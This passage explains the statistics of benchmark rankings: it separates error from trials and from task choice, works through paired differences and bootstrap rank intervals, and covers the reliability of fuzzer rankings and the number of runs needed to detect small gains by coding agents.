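Even when every count is correct, a ranking depends on which trials happened to go well and which tasks the benchmark's designers happened to choose. Evaluators can estimate how much uncertainty comes from each and use those estimates to decide whether extra computing time should go to more trials or more tasks.

### Error from trials and error from tasks

Suppose an entrant's score is its average result over T tasks, with R independent trials on each. Every task has a true average, the value that unlimited trials would give. Let τ be the standard deviation of these true averages over all the tasks the designers could have chosen, and let σ² be the average variance of trials on a single task. Averaging R trials leaves an error with variance σ²/R on each task. Averaging over T tasks then divides everything by T, so the variance of the final score is

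τ²/T + σ²/(TR).

Milletarì and Kundu derive this formula for agents that succeed or fail. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) makes the same distinction for language models and calls the two parts data noise and prediction noise.

The table uses τ = 0.3 and σ = 0.4, which would fit an agent that solves half of its tasks on average.

| Tasks | Trials per task | Standard error for similar tasks | Standard error for these tasks only |
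|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 0.078 | 0.040 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.073 | 0.028 |
| 20 | unlimited | 0.067 | 0 |
| 40 | 5 | 0.055 | 0.028 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.050 | 0.040 |

Doubling the trials per task takes as much computing time as doubling the tasks but helps far less if the claim is about similar tasks. The first and last rows both use 100 trials, but the last has a much smaller error. With only one trial per task, though, an evaluator can't separate σ from τ or see which tasks an agent solves only sometimes.

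The last column leaves out τ²/T, which is correct when the claim concerns exactly these tasks, as in a competition with a fixed suite or a company's tests of its own product. Milletarì and Kundu point out that more attempts can make the remaining error as small as the evaluator likes, but can't correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks. The formula also assumes that the designers drew the tasks independently. An evaluator learns less from ten similar tasks from one source than from ten unrelated ones.

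To get the error for similar tasks, an evaluator can divide the standard deviation of the observed task averages by √T. That standard deviation already includes the variation from both τ and σ, so the evaluator doesn't have to estimate them separately. In the first row, the error is √(0.09 + 0.16/5)/√20, or 0.078.

### Differences on the same tasks

A ranking depends on the differences between entrants' scores. These differences usually vary less from task to task than the scores themselves, because hard tasks tend to be hard for every entrant. The evaluator should therefore subtract one entrant's score from the other's on each task before calculating the error.

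Suppose two entrants both have τ = 0.3 and σ = 0.4, and their true averages have a correlation of 0.9 across tasks. The variance of the true difference is then 2 × 0.09 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.018, compared with 0.18 if the entrants had run on unrelated tasks. With 20 tasks and five trials each, the standard error of the difference is 0.064 instead of 0.110. Doubling the trials lowers it to 0.050, and doubling the tasks lowers it to 0.045. Adding trials now helps almost as much as adding tasks because most of the remaining error comes from trials. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* reports that paired comparisons can detect differences several times smaller than unpaired ones can.

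Milletarì and Kundu's comparison of two versions of Qwen3.8-27B shows why readers need to know what a reported error includes. On the 104 booking tasks in Thinkingbox, the original version solved 53.4% and the further-trained version 62.7%, with standard errors of 3.3 and 3.5 points. Treating the two results as independent gives a standard error of 4.8 points for the gap, but the paper reports 1.1. Pairing the results by task does not fully explain the smaller figure. With 20 trials per task, chance variation within tasks would alone produce an error of 1.1 points, so the published figure appears to leave out differences between tasks. The errors for the other four groups of tasks follow the same pattern.

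The 1.1 points therefore support a claim about these 104 tasks. For a claim about similar tasks, a sign test is safer. The success rate rose on 62 tasks and fell on 24, and two equally good versions would produce a split this uneven less than once in 10,000 comparisons.

### A bootstrap for ranks

The variance formula doesn't cover average ranks, or scores that depend on the best entrant's result. For these, an evaluator can use a *bootstrap*, which redraws the observed results at random and repeats the whole calculation. For a benchmark that uses medians and best-observed normalization, the steps are:

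1. For each entrant on each task, draw as many trials as it ran from its own trials, allowing repeats.
2. Take the median of each new set of trials.
3. Find the highest new median on each task and divide every entrant's median by it.
4. Average the results over tasks, rank the entrants and record the ranks.
5. Repeat this several thousand times and report how often each entrant took each place.

An evaluator who kept the original divisors in step 3 would ignore the uncertainty in the best result. The table shows one redraw of the invented results from the start of the discussion of rankings, with three trials per task.

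| Task | A's trials | B's trials | A redrawn | B redrawn | New medians | New normalized scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48, 50, 52 | 20, 45, 100 | 48, 50, 50 | 20, 20, 100 | 50 and 20 | 1.00 and 0.40 |
| 2 | 19, 20, 21 | 17, 18, 19 | 19, 20, 20 | 17, 18, 18 | 20 and 18 | 1.00 and 0.90 |
| 3 | 28, 30, 32 | 85, 90, 95 | 28, 30, 32 | 85, 90, 90 | 30 and 90 | 0.33 and 1.00 |

With the original trials, B leads by average normalized score, 0.93 to 0.78. In this redraw, A leads, 0.78 to 0.77. B leads by this score in 81% of all possible redraws. By average rank, A leads in 69% of them, B in 26%, and they tie in the rest. Three trials are too few to make these percentages reliable, but the percentages do show that neither B's lead by score nor A's lead by rank is secure.

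These redraws keep the tasks fixed, so they describe how the ranking might change if the evaluator repeated the experiment on the same suite. To support a claim about similar tasks, the evaluator should redraw the tasks, keeping all entrants' trials on each task together so that the comparison stays paired. If the score is a plain average, redrawing the trials as well would count their error twice. In the example with 20 tasks and five trials, doing so would raise the standard error from 0.078 to about 0.086. *RideWay* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use software tools, calculates the intervals on its leaderboard by redrawing its 14 tasks instead of individual trials.

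A narrow lead can mean little. In FuzzBench's May 2024 report, AFL++ won 11 tasks and LibAFL won nine. If an evaluator redraws those 20 tasks at random with replacement, AFL++ wins the majority 59% of the time, LibAFL wins it 25%, and they tie 16%.

### Near-ties at the top

Bootstrap redraws are centered on the observed gaps, including those that arose by chance. If two entrants are equally good but one finishes ahead by one standard error of the difference, that entrant will lead in about 84% of redraws, even though it has a 50% chance of leading in a new experiment.

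In simulations reported in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026), the bootstrap intervals contained the true ranks 98% of the time when no entrants were truly tied, but only 66% of the time when there were ties.

Neuhof and Benjamini instead build each interval from paired tests, corrected for the number of tests. If two of ten entrants are significantly better than A and four are significantly worse, A's interval runs from third to sixth. These intervals contained the true ranks 98% of the time, even with ties.

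They also construct an interval for an entrant's rank on one new task. It comes from the spread of the entrant's intervals on the tasks already run, so it doesn't narrow as the suite grows. This interval is more useful to someone with a single task of their own, but it can be very wide. In their example with 44 prediction models and 51 datasets, they chose settings that guarantee only 45% coverage.

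Another remedy, called the m-out-of-n bootstrap, is to redraw fewer results than the evaluator observed. Each redraw is then noisier, so chance gaps between entrants matter less. *Using the bootstrap to quantify the authority of an empirical ranking* (2009) discusses this method and notes that the evaluator must choose how many results to redraw.

Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, applied it to 173 entries on SWE-bench Verified, the same suite of 500 software repairs that Bjarnason and colleagues used. Each redraw contained 268 tasks. Two entries tied for first with scores of 79.2%. They came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of redraws, and the third-place entry came first in 26.4%. The researchers placed 13 entries in the leading group because their 80% intervals for rank all shared at least one rank. The 500 tasks are too few to order these 13 entries, which may still differ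 in quality.

The winner's score is also likely to be too high, because a ranking selects for good luck as well as ability. Xu and colleagues estimate the excess at 0.9 points for the two leaders. In 2025 the top score on this leaderboard rose 13 times, and seven of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points. They tested their correction for this excess by ranking entries on half of a benchmark's tasks and scoring them again on the other half. Across 14 benchmarks, the average error in the winner's score was 2.38 points without the correction and 0.73 with it.

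### One experiment run three times

An evaluator can also test a ranking directly by repeating the experiment. Metzman and colleagues repeated FuzzBench's main experiment twice with the same fuzzers and tasks, each time running 20 new trials for every fuzzer-task pair. The table shows the results for Honggfuzz and AFL++ in all three rounds.

| | Main experiment | First repeat | Second repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
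| Honggfuzz, average score | 97.76 | 97.05 | 97.30 |
| AFL++, average score | 96.53 | 96.47 | 97.35 |
| Honggfuzz, average rank | 4.45 | 4.82 | 4.50 |
| AFL++, average rank | 3.68 | 3.55 | 3.43 |

The fuzzer with the best average score changed in the second repeat, while AFL++ had the best average rank every time. Metzman and colleagues say they expect such small changes in order when scores are close. They conclude that the results are consistent and reproducible because the groups of significantly different fuzzers stayed the same.

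That reading is fair for the groups but not for first place by average score. Honggfuzz led by an average of 0.59 points, with a standard error of 0.37 calculated from its leads in the three experiments, so even 60 trials per task don't establish which of the two fuzzers scores higher on this suite. All three experiments used the same tasks, so their agreement doesn't show how the fuzzers would rank on other programs. The high agreement between rounds of Accelerate Bench has the same limitation.

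Another experiment used the same tasks but ran each trial for seven days. The average ranks correlated at 0.93 with those from the 23-hour trials, which the researchers take as support for the shorter trials. However, Entropic, a variant of libFuzzer, moved from third to first, and Honggfuzz fell from second to fifth.

### Ranking by coverage and ranking by bugs

Stable coverage rankings are useful to someone looking for bugs only if the fuzzers that cover more code also find more bugs. Böhme, Szekeres and Metzman (2022), in *On the Reliability of Coverage-Based Fuzzer Benchmarking*, tested this with ten fuzzers on 24 programs, again with 20 trials of 23 hours. The fuzzers produced 341,595 bug reports, which the researchers reduced to 235 distinct bugs. The fuzzers found no bugs in seven of the programs.

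As a fuzzer covered more of a program during a run, it also found more bugs, with an average correlation of 0.91 over the programs where fuzzers found bugs. But when the researchers ranked the fuzzers on each program, once by coverage and once by bugs, the agreement between the two rankings was only about 0.50. Both can be true because coverage and bug counts rise during almost any run, whichever fuzzer is ahead. When two fuzzers differed significantly on both measures, the one with more coverage found fewer bugs on about 11% of programs.

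Böhme and colleagues checked whether chance in the trials explained the disagreement between the coverage and bug rankings. They ran 60 trials on ten of the programs and drew two separate sets of 20. The coverage rankings from the two sets agreed very strongly, and using more than 20 trials barely improved the agreement between the coverage and bug rankings.

The choice of programs mattered more. With five programs chosen at random, agreement between the two measures ranged from negligible to very strong. The paper recommends using at least 10 programs, running 10 to 20 trials of 12 to 24 hours each, and reporting both coverage and bugs.

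### Comparing halves of a suite

Madadi and colleagues, who include Böhme, later tested whether bug rankings agree with each other, which that study had not done. They compared random halves of a suite, a measure known in psychology as *split-half reliability*. Their FuzzBench data came from the 2022 study. For Magma, they ran eight fuzzers on 18 tasks containing 138 known bugs, with 20 trials of 23 hours, and added coverage measurement, which Magma lacks.

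They measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation,

1 − 6 × Σd²/(n(n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between a fuzzer's places in the two rankings and n is the number of fuzzers. With nine fuzzers, swapping first and second place lowers the agreement from 1 to 0.98, while swapping first and last lowers it to −0.07.

With all nine tasks in each half of Magma, agreement was 0.78 when ranking by coverage and 0.60 when ranking by bugs. The next table shows how agreement on both suites changes with the number of tasks.

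| Tasks in each half | FuzzBench, coverage | FuzzBench, bugs | Magma, coverage | Magma, bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.07 | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.10 | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.22 | 0.66 | 0.44 |
| 8 | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.77 | 0.60 |

A ranking by bugs on one FuzzBench program barely predicts the ranking on another, with an agreement of 0.07. If γ is the agreement for a suite, the general form of the earlier correction for length gives kγ/(1 + (k − 1)γ) for a suite k times as large. Starting from 0.07 for a single task, it predicts 0.37 for eight tasks, which matches the observed value. By the same formula, a bug ranking would need about 72 tasks like these to be as reliable as a coverage ranking from eight.

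Evaluators can also drop more tasks and running time from a more reliable benchmark. On FuzzBench, six of the 16 tasks were enough for an agreement of 0.9 with the full coverage ranking, but the bug ranking needed 13. One hour of fuzzing was enough for the same agreement with the 23-hour coverage ranking, but the bug ranking needed 21 hours. These agreements are somewhat inflated, because the smaller set of tasks is part of the full suite and the shorter run is part of the full run.

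### Why rare successes rank poorly

Madadi and colleagues suggest that rankings of fuzzers by bugs found are unreliable because bugs are sparse and often need very specific inputs to trigger them. They also found that a fuzzer's performance varied widely between FuzzBench programs. A fuzzer that came first on one half of the suite often came fourth to sixth on the other half.

Split-half agreement can't show how much of the ranking's uncertainty comes from random variation between trials, because the two halves contain different tasks as well as different trials. If fuzzers really are good at different programs, agreement would stay low even with unlimited trials. Resampling the trials while keeping the same 16 tasks would measure the part due to chance.

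With few trials, chance can reverse a ranking. Suppose fuzzer A finds a bug in 10% of trials and fuzzer B finds it in 5%. With 20 trials each, A finds the bug more often in only 61% of experiments, the two tie in 21%, and B finds it more often in 17%. An evaluator would need about 430 trials per fuzzer to have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. If the rates were 50% and 25%, also a factor of two, about 55 trials per fuzzer would be enough.

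FuzzBench's tasks make this worse. Three of the 16 have one known bug, three more have three or four, and one has 49. Average rank weights every task equally, so one hard-to-find bug in one program can affect the result as much as 49 bugs in another. Several fuzzers may find nothing in a program with one bug, and Madadi and colleagues break such ties at random, which by itself lowers the agreement between halves. Magma has fewer bugs in total (138 against 175) but more in most of its programs, which may help explain its higher agreement.

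An evaluator who cares about bugs can still count them, but should publish the number of successful trials behind each rank. Combining results from many bugs also reduces the effect of chance. Coverage gives a steadier ranking, but it doesn't show whether a particular fuzzer triggers a particular kind of bug.

### How many runs a small gain needs

A single score can mislead even on a large suite. Bjarnason and colleagues tested coding agents in 12 combinations of model, scaffold and temperature, running each combination ten times on the same 500 tasks. The gap between a combination's best and worst scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points. The standard deviation of a combination's scores ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5.

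At the median value, two equally good agents that each run once will differ by 2 points or more about 35% of the time. Bjarnason and colleagues warn that improvements of 2 or 3 points reported from single runs may be nothing but noise. To estimate how many runs each agent needs, they use the standard formula

n = 2 × ((1.96 + 0.84) × s/Δ)²,

where s is the standard deviation of a full run's score and Δ is the gain to detect. The value 1.96 sets the 5% significance level and 0.84 sets 80% power.

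| Gain to detect | s = 0.7 points | s = 1.5 points | s = 1.8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 | 36 | 51 |
| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |

At the median, nine runs per agent are enough to detect a gain of 2 points, but detecting a gain of 1 point takes 36 runs, or 18,000 attempts, per agent. The smallest numbers in the table are too low in practice, because the formula assumes that the evaluator already knows s, and one or two runs are too few to estimate it.

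The number of runs needed also depends on the size of the suite. With a quarter as many tasks of the same kind, s would double and the evaluator would need four times as many runs. Each run would include a quarter as many attempts, so the total number of attempts would stay the same.

All these figures apply to gains on the same 500 tasks. If the true gain varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 20 points, using the average over 500 tasks to estimate the gain on similar tasks leaves a standard error of 0.9 points, however many times the agents run. Detecting a 1-point gain on similar tasks would take about 3,100 tasks, even with unlimited runs on each.
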